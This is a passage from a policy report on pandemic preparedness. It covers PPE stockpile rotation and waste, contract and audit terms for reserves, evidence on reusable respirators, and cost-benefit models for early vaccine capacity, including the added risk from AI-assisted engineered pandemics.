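| Forecast to expire by 2030/31 | 96 million | 376 million |

Ontario's contract provides for 125 million N95s over five years, and the auditor forecasts that about three-quarters of them will expire. The province was buying almost as many each year as it could rotate in total.

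The masks forecast to expire cost about C$126 million, less than 5% of the C$2.7 billion that two Ontario ministries spent on PPE in the first two years of the pandemic. The contracts could therefore still be worthwhile as insurance. But the auditor found that officials had not given much thought to a fall in demand when they signed, so the province did not choose this level of waste deliberately. The contracts also fixed the type of surgical mask, and many health organisations have since moved to a more protective one.

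The province also wrote off C$1.4 billion of goods between 2021/22 and 2024/25. This total is weaker evidence about rotation, because much of the stock came from emergency purchases, some of it of poor quality, and the total includes test kits and intensive-care supplies.

Storage is expensive too. Supply Ontario spent C$58 million on warehousing and transport in 2024/25, compared with C$69 million on new PPE. At the end of that year, 32% of the items in its warehouses were unusable, mainly because the agency had waited for the province to approve and fund their disposal.

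### State stockpiles in the US

American states had an even harder problem, because a state health department treats few patients itself. Unless it arranges for hospitals to use its stock, U is close to zero and almost everything it buys will expire.

GAO surveyed 62 states, cities and territories and found that 57 had started or expanded a stockpile during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some officials said they had no money to store, replace or dispose of the goods. One jurisdiction had thrown away large numbers of expired N95s after the 2009 pandemic and was facing the same problem. Congress had authorised a pilot programme of grants for state stockpiles but had not specifically funded it.

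Peltz and Lieb (2023) found in *States trash masks and pandemic gear as huge stockpiles linger and expire* that at least 15 states had discarded PPE, including more than 18 million masks and 22 million gowns. The true total is higher, because only about half the states replied and some gave no exact figures. Maryland alone disposed of supplies worth more than $93 million. Ohio threw away 7.2 million gowns and auctioned another 393,000 for $2,451. The state had also distributed more than 227 million items during the pandemic, so most of what it bought was not wasted.

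States have since made different choices. Missouri keeps a 90-day supply, including expired goods that it expects the federal government to allow in an emergency. Pennsylvania is aiming for 15 days because it has to pay for replacements. Wisconsin's health department asked for $17.2 million to keep a 60-day supply for two years, but legislators removed the money from the budget and the department began closing the warehouse.

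Washington State had discarded more than 14 million gowns and 5 million surgical masks by July 2023, according to The Lund Report's *WA health officials throw away millions of pandemic supplies* (2024). The state still had more than 13 million N95s in February 2024 (Crosscut, 2024). Hospitals would have to take about 2.6 million a year to keep that stock from expiring.

Federal policy now relies more heavily on these stockpiles. According to Christie's *Strategic National Stockpile Overview* (2026), states are responsible for goods they can normally buy commercially, and share responsibility with the federal government for goods that become scarce in an emergency. N95s seem to be a shared responsibility. As of March 2026, the White House and the health department were still discussing what to do with the federal stockpile's PPE.

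### Reserves held by companies in Switzerland and Finland

Switzerland avoids much of this waste by making companies hold the reserve. Its National Economic Supply Act requires firms that import or make certain essential goods, including some medicines, to keep a minimum stock. The firm owns the goods and sells them in its normal business, but must replace what it sells. The government guarantees loans to finance the stock, and industry funds use a levy on the goods to help cover the cost of holding it.

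Finland has a similar rule for medicines. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must hold three to ten months' normal use of listed drugs, depending on the drug. The National Emergency Supply Agency, which draws on an energy levy, compensates companies for part of the cost and keeps separate state reserves.

Stocks measured in months of normal use are easy to rotate because they are far below the limit, but they are small compared with what a pandemic would require. Ten months' use in the earlier example would be about 33 million respirators, or less than a week's supply for 5 million workers. In 2020 Finland opened its state reserve of protective equipment but still had to buy masks from China in a hurry, and some were unsuitable for hospitals. The Swiss and Finnish systems are good for covering an interruption in imports, but a government preparing for an engineered pandemic would need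 to add to them.

### Extending shelf life

Rotation cannot work for a drug that nobody uses in a normal year, such as an antidote to a nerve agent, so the government can only make each purchase last longer. Since 1986 the US has done this through the Shelf-Life Extension Program, in which the FDA tests federally stockpiled drugs that are nearing expiry. According to ASPR's *Inventory Overview*, the national stockpile submits a drug only if testing is cheaper than replacement and the drug has stayed in approved storage under federal control. A first successful test usually extends the expiry date by 12 to 24 months, and later tests may extend it further.

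Maintaining 10 million courses of a drug with a five-year shelf life means replacing 2 million a year. Extending the shelf life by two years cuts that to about 1.4 million. In 2012 the stockpile stopped putting new dates on packages because relabelling was slow and expensive, and it could not send out the drugs during the work. It announces the new dates online or in letters to doctors instead.

The programme does not cover vaccines, PPE or state stockpiles. Federal officials considered admitting state drug stocks in 2006 and 2007 but decided it would take too much money and staff. In 2019 the FDA published instructions for states that wanted to test their own supplies of one antibiotic, but few used them.

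Respirators have no equivalent programme. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which certifies them in the US, stops counting a respirator as approved when its shelf life ends. In November 2026 it published a method for checking old stock, as reported in Occupational Health & Safety's *New NIOSH Bulletin Explains How to Sample and Test Stockpiled Respirators* (2026). The owner takes 40 respirators at random from each production lot and has a laboratory run three pass/fail tests on them.

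Testing 40 items from a lot can show that the lot has deteriorated badly, but it can miss a small share of defects. Even if all 40 passed, up to about 7% of the lot could plausibly still fail. NIOSH officials also told GAO that their own testing shows only how equipment performs on the day it is tested, so they can't use it to set a new expiry date. Sample testing is most useful for deciding what to keep as a last resort, and it might have saved some of the expired masks that France destroyed.

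### The Defense Health Agency's request

In June 2026 the US military's Defense Health Agency asked companies how they would run a rotated reserve. Its *Market Research for Vendor-Managed Inventory of N95 Respirators and Pandemic Medical Supplies* (2026) describes a stock of up to 9 million N95s. The vendor would buy, store, rotate and replace them, and would have to be able to ship within 72 hours. The agency also asked about surge capacity and expects to add surgical masks, gloves, gowns and medicines later.

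Nine million respirators would give 100,000 staff one each per day for 90 days. If the respirators have a five-year shelf life, the vendor would need to sell at least 1.8 million a year to replace them all before they expire. A distributor that also supplies civilian hospitals could probably sell that many, even if military hospitals used fewer.

The request was market research, with replies due by 17 July. The agency did not promise to invite bids, and the public listings show no contract award. A later contract would be a useful test of vendor-managed inventory for respirators, particularly if the agency published how many expired and how quickly the vendor delivered in drills.

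### Contract terms and audits

Hospitals may refuse reserve stock even when it is free. In 2024/25, Ontario hospitals received 3% of the PPE that Supply Ontario distributed. About 90% of them already bought through one shared purchasing organisation and had long-term commitments. A government can avoid this problem by running the reserve through the distributor that hospitals already use and having hospitals agree to a minimum yearly purchase. This is easier in Alberta and British Columbia, where a public health agency in each province buys PPE for the hospitals. Auditors can check rotation by comparing the amount hospitals take each year with the size of the reserve divided by its shelf life in years (S ÷ L).

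Goods also have to leave the reserve early enough to be used. Supply Ontario tried to place items with less than 90 days left, but found takers for only 2.6 million in a year when 225 million expired. Several hospitals and care homes said six months' notice would be more practical, so the contract should require release at least six months before expiry.

A respirator is of little use if it does not fit the worker's face. California had a large stock of N95s for the 2009 pandemic, but few health workers passed a fit test with them, according to a Kaiser Permanente executive at the National Academies workshop. Supply Ontario stocks only one model, so hospitals must test their staff on it before using it.

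*Tips for Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile* (Moore, Greenawald and colleagues, 2024) advises buying the respirator models that staff have already passed fit tests with. A buyer that doesn't know which those are can require models that meet a US standard for fitting at least half the population. That standard still leaves many people without a good fit, so the contract should require several models and let the buyer change the mix each year. Auditors can then compare the models in the warehouse with hospitals' fit-test records.

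Double counting happens when a vendor promises the same box to two customers, or when state and federal planners both rely on it. The Defense Health Agency wants to track lot numbers and expiry dates in real time, but tracking would not show whether the vendor had promised the same lots to someone else. The contract should assign each lot to one buyer and make the vendor disclose its other reserve commitments. Auditors should count the stock in all the vendor's warehouses on the same day and compare the total with everything the vendor has promised.

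Rotating stock requires good records, which Ontario did not have. Its warehouse companies used different codes for the same product, and staff combined the companies' figures by hand in daily spreadsheets. When the auditors asked for detailed delivery reports, Supply Ontario took weeks to produce them.

A vendor may also run the reserve down, either to save money in a quiet year or to profit from a shortage. Paying only for units that inspectors find on unannounced visits would discourage running it down to save money. Deterring sales during a shortage takes a much larger penalty. At the highest price France paid for FFP2 masks in 2020, a vendor that secretly sold a million reserved masks could have gained about €3.6 million, so losing a year's storage fee would not deter it. The penalty should therefore be tied to the market price at the time of the shortfall. Alternatively, the government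 can own the masks until they rotate out, so that a vendor who sold them early would be selling government property.

A single drill can test both delivery and the size of the reserve. The buyer could order a tenth of the stock without warning and measure the time from order to arrival. Supply Ontario's orders took nine days on average, three times the limit in the military's request. The agency did not know this because it measured only shipping and delivery, not the time it spent processing orders.

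## Trials of equipment that works against an unknown pathogen

Even a well-run reserve is worth paying for only if its goods work against whatever pathogen appears. When a patient may have a viral haemorrhagic fever such as Ebola, hospital staff may have to choose their respiratory protection before anyone knows the diagnosis, as Stone notes in *Respiratory Protection for VHFs* (2026). Early in an engineered pandemic, workers in every essential workplace could face the same choice.

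Respirators are the strongest candidate because a filter stops particles whatever they contain. They help only against airborne pathogens, but workplaces have few other ways to avoid those.

### Filters and seals

A reusable respirator is a rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters. Particles can reach the wearer through the filter or through gaps between the mask and the face:

*share of particles inhaled ≈ share that passes the filter + share that leaks around the edges*

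An N95 filter lets through up to 5% of test particles. Reusable respirators can take P100 filters, which let through no more than 0.03%, according to a position paper from the Canadian Society of Otolaryngology. If another 5% leaks around the edges of each mask, the N95 wearer inhales up to about 10% of the particles and the P100 wearer about 5%, which only a better seal can reduce much further.

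*The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection* (Walker, Straus and colleagues, 2024) describes a meeting at Johns Hopkins University between health workers, officials and manufacturers, where one speaker concluded that reusable respirators protect people better mainly because they leak less. Official ratings don't reflect this. According to *Staff and physician protection in neurointervention during the coronavirus disease-2019 pandemic*, most half-face reusable models have a protection factor of at least 10, meaning that no more than a tenth of the contaminants should get inside. US regulators also give N95s a factor of 10.

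*Effectiveness of Elastomeric Half-Mask Respirators vs N95 Filtering Facepiece Respirators* (Barros, Sifri and colleagues, 2021) tested whether respirators stay sealed during hard physical work. One hundred hospital staff did chest compressions on a dummy for up to two minutes while breathing air that contained a bitter mist. Of the 64 wearing N95s, 18 tasted the mist, which meant their masks were leaking. None of the 36 wearing reusable respirators tasted it, although with so few people the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%.

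The researchers did not assign the masks at random. The hospital also disinfected its N95s and reused them up to six times, which may have loosened them. But it gave reusable respirators to staff who could not get a good fit with any of its N95s, so that group was probably harder to fit.

### Hospital roll-outs

Before COVID-19, reusable respirators were standard in many industries but rare in hospitals. The National Academies found only two US health institutions that relied mainly on them, according to AIHA's *Report Examines Potential for Use of Elastomeric Respirators in Healthcare*.

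In March 2020 Allegheny Health Network began giving reusable elastomeric masks to staff at its nine hospitals in Pennsylvania and New York. Of nearly 2,000 people who took a fit test, 94% could wear one. The network's need for N95s fell by almost 95% in a month, and nobody who had switched asked to go back, according to the American College of Surgeons' *Reusable elastomeric masks provide a more durable, less costly, longer-term option* (2020). The network's staff calculated that the new masks cost no more than a tenth as much per month as disinfecting and reusing N95s. They based this on one intensive care unit and a shortage price of $3 per N95, so the saving would be smaller in normal times.

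A longer trial, *Provider experiences with daily use of elastomeric half-mask respirators in health care* (Lane, Pompeii and colleagues), followed 183 staff at two hospitals for three months in late 2021. Participants had little trouble with most physical tasks, such as changing wound dressings, but in half of their reports they said it was hard to talk to patients and families. They said they disinfected the mask after 85% of removals, and many complained that cleaning and drying took too long.

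These results may be better than an emergency programme would achieve. The participants were volunteers who could earn up to $450 for completing surveys, and most wore the mask for only one to three hours a shift. They also reported their own cleaning. Walker and colleagues cite research that found cleaning inadequate when hospitals left it to individuals, and suggest a central department could do it instead.

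In 2021 the US national stockpile sent reusable respirators to hospitals, fire departments and other organisations, which was closer to an emergency roll-out. *Examining the Roles of Training, Fit Testing, and Safety Climate* (Edirisooriya and Haas, 2023) reports a survey of 882 users. About 34% had not had a fit test and 37% had received no training, though some may have received them later. Trained users rated their confidence that the respirator would protect them from COVID-19 at 80 out of 100, compared with 64 for untrained users.

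Older models also let out unfiltered breath through a valve, so an infected wearer could endanger patients. The stockpile bought newer designs that either filter exhaled air or have no valve. Users must still be clean-shaven for a proper seal, according to the National Academies. Workers who can't wear a tight mask need a powered respirator, which blows filtered air into a hood or mask.

### Filtering particles and preventing infection

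None of these studies measured infections. The main randomised trials that did so compared disposable respirators with surgical masks, and their results conflict.

The largest US trial, *N95 Respirators vs Medical Masks for Preventing Influenza Among Health Care Personnel* (Radonovich et al., 2019), assigned 2,862 outpatient staff to wear N95s or medical masks near patients with respiratory illness. Influenza infected 8.2% of the N95 group per season and 7.2% of the mask group, a difference that could be due to chance. *Medical Masks Versus N95 Respirators for Preventing COVID-19 Among Health Care Workers* (Loeb et al., 2022) reports a trial of about 1,000 people in four countries. COVID-19 infected 9.3% of the N95 group and 10.5% of the mask group. The margin of error included both a substantial benefit from N95s and a modest disadvantage.

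Trials in Beijing hospitals were more favourable to N95s. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of N95 respirators and medical masks to protect healthcare workers* (Mukerji, MacIntyre and colleagues, 2017) based a cost model on two of them. In the second (MacIntyre and colleagues, 2013), 17% of staff who wore surgical masks developed a respiratory illness within about a month, compared with 12% of those who wore N95s only for high-risk tasks and 7% of those who wore them throughout their shifts. But the researchers counted illnesses mostly by symptoms, and participants knew which mask they had.

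A 2023 review by Cochrane, which pools medical trials, found that wearing N95 respirators instead of surgical masks made little or no difference to rates of confirmed influenza. Greenhalgh, MacIntyre and colleagues (2024), in *Masks and respirators for prevention of respiratory infections*, replied that such reviews had combined trials of continuous and occasional use. They concluded that respirators work better than masks, especially when people wear them continuously.

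Suppose a surgical mask blocks half of a worker's exposure to a virus and a respirator blocks 90%. If workers wear them during all their exposure, the respirator group has 80% fewer infections than the mask group. If they wear them during only a tenth of it, because most exposure happens at home or in the break room, the difference shrinks to about 4%, which few trials could detect.

Sceptics are right that handing out respirators for occasional use does not reliably prevent more infections than surgical masks do. But respirators could still work in an engineered pandemic, when frightened workers would have more reason to keep them on. A purchaser should treat the laboratory figures as an upper limit on protection, and pay for the training and comfortable designs that make constant use realistic.

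### Storage and approval

A respirator's facepiece may last ten years in storage but its filter only five, according to Lab Manager's *NIOSH Resource Outlines Key Respirator Shelf Life Practices for PPE Stockpiles*. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that a stock of reusable respirators takes up about 1.5% of the warehouse space needed for an equivalent stock of N95s.

Hospitals use so few reusable respirators that they could not rotate a large reserve. One participant at the Johns Hopkins meeting thought the government would have to store the whole reserve centrally. A distributor that also supplies factories and construction companies could rotate some of it, provided those customers accepted the models hospitals need.

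A ten-year stock also depends on its manufacturer. NIOSH approval can end early if the manufacturer withdraws the product or fails to maintain quality, as Moore and colleagues explain. NIOSH also approves each facepiece with particular filters, so a government that owns millions of one model can't simply switch to another company's filters, and the manufacturer could raise the price. The original contract should therefore fix the price of filters and require the manufacturer to keep the approval for the life of the stock.

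US rules make reusable respirators somewhat harder to adopt. Walker and colleagues report that hospitals could use new reusable designs only under an FDA emergency authorisation. A proposed federal rule would end medical checks for people who wear N95s or loose-fitting powered respirators, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Respiratory Protection* (2026). It would keep them for people who wear reusable half-masks, which would give employers another reason to stay with disposables.

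### A stock for 20 million workers

If a country has 20 million essential workers and mask factories need 120 days to catch up with demand, one disposable respirator per worker per day comes to 2.4 billion. In early 2020, *Immediate-use steam sterilization sterilizes N95 masks without mask damage*, by Carrillo, Floyd and colleagues, cited a larger estimate of 3.5 billion for US health workers alone. The US stockpile held about 540 million N95s in 2022, according to the Federation of American Scientists, enough to last the 20 million workers 27 days.

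The alternative is one reusable respirator for each worker. Johns Hopkins recommends that the US start with 200,000, mainly for hospital staff, at a cost of about $10 million. That implies a price of $50 each, so 20 million would cost $1 billion before filters and fitting. The table assumes that an N95 costs between 50 cents and $1, and uses Allegheny's price of $10 for a filter. The lower figures for reusable respirators assume one filter per worker, and the higher ones assume a new filter every month.

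| | Disposable N95s | Reusable respirators |
|---|---|---|
| Units for 120 days | 2.4 billion | 20 million, plus 20–80 million filters |
| Purchase cost | $1.2–2.4 billion | $1.2–1.8 billion |
| Purchase cost if factories need 180 days | $1.8–3.6 billion | $1.2–2.2 billion |
| Yearly cost of replacing expired stock | $240–480 million | $140–260 million |

Reusable respirators are usually cheaper, but the savings depend on how often workers change filters. Filters clog slowly in clean indoor air, so most people probably wouldn't need to change them monthly. The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost to employers at about $3 per worker per year, which seems to leave out filters. Adding one to four $10 filters every five years raises it to between $5 and $11.

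The best argument for disposables is that workers could reuse them. If each N95 lasted five days, the country would need only 480 million, at a total of $240–480 million, much less than the reusable stock would cost. But in the trial by Barros and colleagues, more than a quarter of the N95s, many of them probably reused, leaked during chest compressions. Reusable respirators would also keep working if the factories took longer than planned, after a stock of disposables had run out.

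Fitting could take longer than the shortage. At one of the hospitals in Lane's trial, a fit test and training took 60 minutes per person. If 10,000 testers each saw eight people a day, they would need 250 days to reach 20 million workers. Most of the fitting therefore has to happen before the emergency, and employers would have to repeat it as staff change.

Powered respirators could cost more than the rest of the stock. Walker and colleagues report that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific recommended making them 10% of the stock. *Aerosol-generating otolaryngology procedures and the need for enhanced PPE* prices them at about $1,400 each, so 2 million would cost about $2.8 billion. A cheaper model would save more than any plausible discount on ordinary masks.

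### Cleaning the air

Air filters and germicidal ultraviolet light protect everyone in a room, including people not wearing masks. If the air is well mixed, the concentration of germs is inversely proportional to the rate at which clean air replaces it, so going from two air changes an hour to eight cuts the concentration by three-quarters. Ultraviolet light has a similar effect by inactivating germs in the air.

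*Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues, 2022) reports that five ultraviolet lamps cut the level of live bacteria released into a test room by 98%, equivalent to adding 184 air changes an hour. Evidence that ultraviolet lamps prevent infections is much weaker. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of an older type of ultraviolet system in four Australian care homes and found no clear reduction in infections on their main measure, partly because residents can catch infections in rooms without lamps.

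Systems already installed would help on the first day, and governments could ship portable filters within days. Fitting lamps or ventilation in thousands of buildings would take months. Neither technology offers much protection against a pathogen that spreads by touch or passes directly between people standing close together.

### Antivirals and vaccine platforms

A broad-spectrum antiviral is a drug that works against several kinds of virus, though activity in the laboratory does not guarantee that it will be useful against each disease. Researchers had tested remdesivir against Ebola before COVID-19 appeared, so a large COVID-19 trial could begin in February 2020. Hospital patients who received the drug recovered in a median of 10 days, compared with 15 on placebo. But in the earlier Ebola trial, 53% of patients given remdesivir died, compared with about 35% of those given either of two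 antibody treatments.

A stockpiled antiviral could reach patients within days, but doctors would first have to find out whether it worked against the new pathogen. Stocking several drugs that work in different ways would make it harder for an attacker to choose a pathogen that none of them affects, but few proven drugs exist.

Vaccine platforms are production methods, such as mRNA, that manufacturers can adapt to a new pathogen. Moderna gave its first COVID-19 trial dose about nine weeks after scientists published the virus's genome. But speed does not guarantee that a vaccine will work. Moderna's mRNA vaccine against cytomegalovirus, a common herpesvirus, failed its late-stage trial in 2025. An attacker could also choose a pathogen that is hard to vaccinate against.

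### Matching goods to contracts

| Good | Earliest help | Most suitable commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable respirators | First day, if already fitted | Stock, with a long-term contract for filters |
| Disposable N95s | First day, until the stock runs out | Rotated stock plus a capacity contract |
| Cheaper powered respirators | Years, because firms have to develop them | AMC, then stock |
| Portable air filters | Days | Small stock plus a capacity contract |
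| Ultraviolet lamps | First day where installed | Larger infection trials, then a capacity contract |
| Broad-spectrum antivirals | Days for existing drugs, years for new ones | Stock of proven drugs and an AMC for new ones |
| Vaccine platforms | Several months | Capacity contract |

Respirators should be the first commitment because they are available now and their usefulness depends least on predicting the pathogen. An advance market commitment (AMC) makes more sense for products that firms could improve but have little incentive to. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using one to encourage better reusable respirators and lower the price of powered ones. The reasoning behind a proposed AMC for antivirals is similar.

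The Federation would also let employers meet a requirement for one reusable respirator per critical worker by holding an option to buy from a manufacturer that has proved it can expand production quickly. This saves storage but leaves workers unprotected until the respirators arrive, so it suits replacements and spares better than the initial supply.

The great majority of respirators in the US stockpile are still foreign-made disposables, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Reusable Respirators to Protect Workers at Risk During Emergencies*. The Center asks Congress to fund reusable respirators and to direct officials to set a formal requirement for them. Walker and colleagues recommend spreading purchases of reusable respirators over their shelf life to give manufacturers steady orders. For 20 million workers, that means buying 2 million respirators a year for ten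 years, at about $100 million a year excluding filters. But after three years, only 6 million workers would have one. A government that expects AI to raise the risk soon should buy a larger share at the start, even if that makes later orders less regular.

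## Cost-benefit models of preparing early

Buying protection early costs money every year, and it pays off only if a pandemic comes. To judge whether it is worthwhile, a government has to estimate how often pandemics happen, how much damage they do and how much of that damage the purchase would prevent. Economists have made these estimates most fully for vaccine factories.

### What natural pandemics cost

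*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) starts from a list of 476 significant epidemics since 1600. Historians have figures for both deaths and duration for 271 of them. The paper measures an epidemic's intensity in deaths per thousand people worldwide per year.

Severe pandemics are so rare that a few recent decades contain too few to count, but medicine has changed too much for the frequencies of the 1600s to apply today. The economists therefore use the long record only to work out how many small epidemics there are for each large one. They use the most recent 20 years of data, seven of which had a detectable epidemic, to estimate how often epidemics of any size arrive:

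*yearly chance of a pandemic at least this severe = 7/20 × chance that an epidemic is at least this severe*

For a pandemic like COVID-19 the last term is about 2.7%, so the yearly chance is about 1%, or once in 105 years.

The economists then convert the harm from each pandemic into dollars. They value a death at $1.3 million, a world average based on what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. To estimate lost output, they fit a line through five outbreaks: the 1918 influenza, SARS, Ebola, Zika and COVID-19. On that line, an outbreak ten times as deadly does only about three times as much economic damage. They assume that lost schooling costs 72% as much as lost output, which was the ratio for COVID-19.

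A pandemic that killed one person in every thousand in a year would cause about 7.9 million deaths, a loss valued at about $10 trillion. It would also reduce output by 2.1%, or roughly $2 trillion, and lost schooling would add about $1.5 trillion, for a total of nearly $14 trillion.

Weighting every possible pandemic by its probability gives an expected loss of $17.8 trillion over all future years, after discounting at 4% a year. This is equivalent to $712 billion a year, and deaths account for 73% of the loss. The yearly figure is an average that allows for future generations being richer and so having more to lose. The expected loss in the first year is about $430 billion, including the loss from about 240,000 expected deaths.

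Other forecasts of natural pandemics are higher. Glennerster and colleagues' later World Bank chapter cites a model by Madhav and colleagues in which respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, about ten times as many. *Pandemic preparedness and response* cites an estimated 27.5% chance of a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 within ten years, or about 3% a year. The probability is therefore uncertain by a factor of three even for natural pandemics.

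### What earlier vaccination would save

The programme in the 2023 paper would build enough factory capacity for 24 billion extra courses of vaccine a year. It would build far more capacity than the world's population needs because many vaccines would fail and their production lines might be slow to convert. Construction would cost $60 billion, at an average of $2.50 per course of yearly capacity. Replacing the 8% of capacity that wears out each year would cost about $5 billion a year.

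The economists compare this programme with waiting for a pandemic and then building vaccine production capacity as fast as possible, up to 4.5 billion courses a year. The programme would vaccinate 70% of the world's population within six months, about seven months sooner than waiting would.

The model assumes that vaccination brings the largest benefits at the start, when the most vulnerable people get their doses. It assumes that vaccinating the first 13% of the population removes about 40% of the harm that vaccines can prevent, vaccinating half removes 82%, and vaccinating 70% removes all of it. The model also assumes that better treatment, contact tracing and other measures would remove half of the total harm, so vaccines can prevent only the other half.

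| Present value, up to and including the next major pandemic | Build early | Wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | $785 billion | $246 billion | $539 billion |
| Cost | $50 billion | $15 billion | $35 billion |
| Net benefit | $735 billion | $231 billion | $504 billion |

The cost of building early looks low because the model assumes that owners earn back 70% of it by making routine vaccines between pandemics. That seems optimistic for so many factories. Without that income, the cost would rise by about $100 billion, but the programme would still have a net gain of about $400 billion over waiting.

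Returns diminish as the programme grows. Building half the capacity would cost $30 billion up front and produce a net gain of $303 billion. Nearly doubling it would cost $113 billion and raise the gain to $705 billion. A government that can't afford the full programme would therefore get most of the benefit by building half of it.

If the US built enough capacity for its own population and no other country did the same, it would gain $61 billion, or $183 per person. Scaled by population, its share of the programme would cost about $2.5 billion up front and $200 million a year. The annual cost is less than a quarter of what Congress gave BioShield for 2026. This calculation probably understates the gain from the US government's point of view, because it values American deaths at the world average. The study the economists took that average from puts the US figure at $7.2 million.

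When one country pays for new capacity, other buyers also benefit, so each country has some reason to let its neighbours pay. But a country that expects nobody else to build capacity has more reason to build it itself.

### Why later figures differ

The World Bank chapter uses the same model but reports the harm prevented, $539 billion before subtracting costs, instead of the net gain of $504 billion. It describes the capacity as 24 billion doses, while the paper's figure is 24 billion courses of two doses each. Both put the cost at $60 billion. The chapter adds that the programme would cost about $4,000 per year of life saved, a third of average world income per person.

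A 2026 preprint on the costs and impact of advance vaccine investments simulates 2,048 pathogens in different types of country. It covers only coronaviruses related to SARS, which by its estimate will cause about a fifth of epidemics. In the model, each government chooses the closure policy that does the least damage overall.

| | 2023 paper | 2026 preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Any pathogen | SARS-like coronaviruses |
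| Extra capacity | 24 billion courses a year | 2 billion doses a year |
| Period | Up to the next major pandemic | 2050 to 2099 |
| Harm prevented by capacity alone | $539 billion | $0.39–1.1 trillion |
| Harm prevented by capacity and a vaccine in 100 days | Not estimated | $2.6–7.4 trillion |

The preprint's totals are larger mainly because they cover 50 years of possible pandemics and do not discount distant benefits relative to the size of the economy. With a 4% discount rate and 3% growth, they fall by about 40%. Reserving capacity for the extra 2 billion doses would cost about $1.1 billion a year at the higher of the two possible prices for EU FAB.

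Reserved manufacturing capacity is worth more to a purchaser when research also shortens vaccine development. If a vaccine takes a year to develop, reserving capacity for 2 billion extra doses prevents only 2–2.7% of the losses from a pandemic of the severity expected once in 30 years. Rich countries reach 40% coverage one week sooner, because the factories have no vaccine to make for most of the first year. A 100-day vaccine without extra capacity prevents 8–10% of the losses, and the two together prevent 12–15%, more than the sum of their separate effects.

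Estimates of the benefit of preparing early depend as much on what is counted as on the model. *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026), from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), estimates that having COVID-19 vaccines ready within 100 days would have saved the world $1.4 trillion in productivity. *100-Day Mission for Future Pandemic Vaccines* puts the benefit at about $14 trillion because it values the years of life saved. A finance ministry that counts only output will therefore want to spend much less on preparation than a health ministry that counts deaths.

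### Adding the risk of an attack

This method can't estimate the probability of an engineered pandemic because there are no past cases to count, and a long period without one is only weak evidence of safety. If the risk had been 2% a year, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance of no attack in 50 years. Only the last few years, in which AI models have been able to help with biology, provide much evidence about the current risk, and there would be about the same chance of three years without an attack even if the risk were 30% a year.

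The historical severity curve is equally hard to apply to deliberate attacks. Using it assumes that the ratio of large to small epidemics stays the same, but an attacker would choose a pathogen for the damage it could do.

A purchaser can still work out what the added risk is worth by treating its probability as a separate estimate:

*extra yearly benefit = Δp × D × s*

Here Δp is the added yearly probability of a pandemic, D is the damage it would do and s is the share of that damage the purchase would prevent. If Δp is 0.5%, D is $10 trillion and s is 20%, the benefit is $10 billion a year.

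The vaccine programme costs about $7.4 billion a year, assuming 4% interest on the $60 billion for construction. For each term listed, the table gives the value at which the extra benefit would just cover that cost, with the other terms unchanged.

| Term | Starting value | Lower value | Higher value | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added probability | 0.5% | 0.1%: $2 billion | 1.2%: $24 billion | 0.37% |
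| Damage | $10 trillion | $1 trillion: $1 billion | $30 trillion: $30 billion | $7.4 trillion |
| Share prevented | 20% | 6%: $3 billion | 40%: $20 billion | 15% |

In the forecasts discussed earlier, AI's contribution ranges from almost nothing to 1.2 percentage points a year, with 0.4 as a middle case, so the break-even probability is well within the range. But 20% is too generous for vaccine factories alone, because the $539 billion in the 2023 paper is about 6% of the $8.4 trillion in expected losses from the next major pandemic. At 6%, AI would have to add about 1.2 percentage points a year, the top of the range, for AI risk to justify the whole programme.

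The programme already pays for itself against natural pandemics, so the added risk from AI is a reason to build more than natural pandemics alone would justify. If the natural risk of a pandemic like COVID-19 is 1% a year and AI adds 0.4 percentage points, each factory is worth about 40% more. If the natural risk is 3%, the increase is only about 13%.

Both percentages are based on the assumption that the added pandemics would be as bad as COVID-19, but the forecasters were estimating the chance of at least 100,000 deaths. An outbreak that killed 100,000 people would do about $0.6 trillion of damage by the 2023 paper's valuation. Multiplying the forecasters' probability by $10 trillion therefore overstates the benefit unless most attacks that kill at least 100,000 people kill far more.

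Cheaper purchases need to prevent much less damage to be worthwhile. By the earlier estimates, reusable respirators for 20 million workers would cost at most $260 million a year. If an attack would cost the country $1 trillion and the added probability is 0.5%, the respirators would pay for themselves by preventing about 5% of the damage.

### Dividing the money between stock and capacity

A government also has to decide how to split its spending between stockpiled goods and factories that can make them later. *Preparing for Pandemics* presents an operations-research model that combines the three layers described earlier: stock, reserved factories and other manufacturers that convert their lines. Because conversion takes time, the model has two periods, and converted lines produce goods only in the second. Reserving capacity saves money only if it is cheap relative to holding stock, in which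 case the government needs less stock and is also less likely to run short.

A simplified version shows what the balance depends on. Suppose demand is steady through an emergency and the reserved factory delivers nothing until its ramp time is over. Each unit of daily output then replaces one unit of stock for every remaining day, as long as the factory makes less than people use:

*highest yearly fee worth paying per unit of daily output = yearly cost of holding one unit of stock × (length of emergency − ramp time)*

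A 50-cent respirator that lasts five years costs 10 cents a year to replace. The first three rows of the table add 2 cents for storage, and the last doubles the total cost.

| Length of emergency | Ramp time | Yearly cost of holding one respirator | Highest fee worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 days | 90 days | 12 cents | $32 |
| 360 days | 180 days | 12 cents | $22 |
| 120 days | 90 days | 12 cents | $3.60 |
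| 360 days | 90 days | 24 cents | $65 |

The pathogen's speed of spread has the largest effect on how to divide money between stock and factory capacity. If a fast pathogen does most of its damage within 120 days, a factory that needs 90 days to start is worth about a ninth as much as it would be in a year-long emergency, and the government should put almost all the money into stock. The case for capacity is stronger when storage is expensive or the factory can start quickly.

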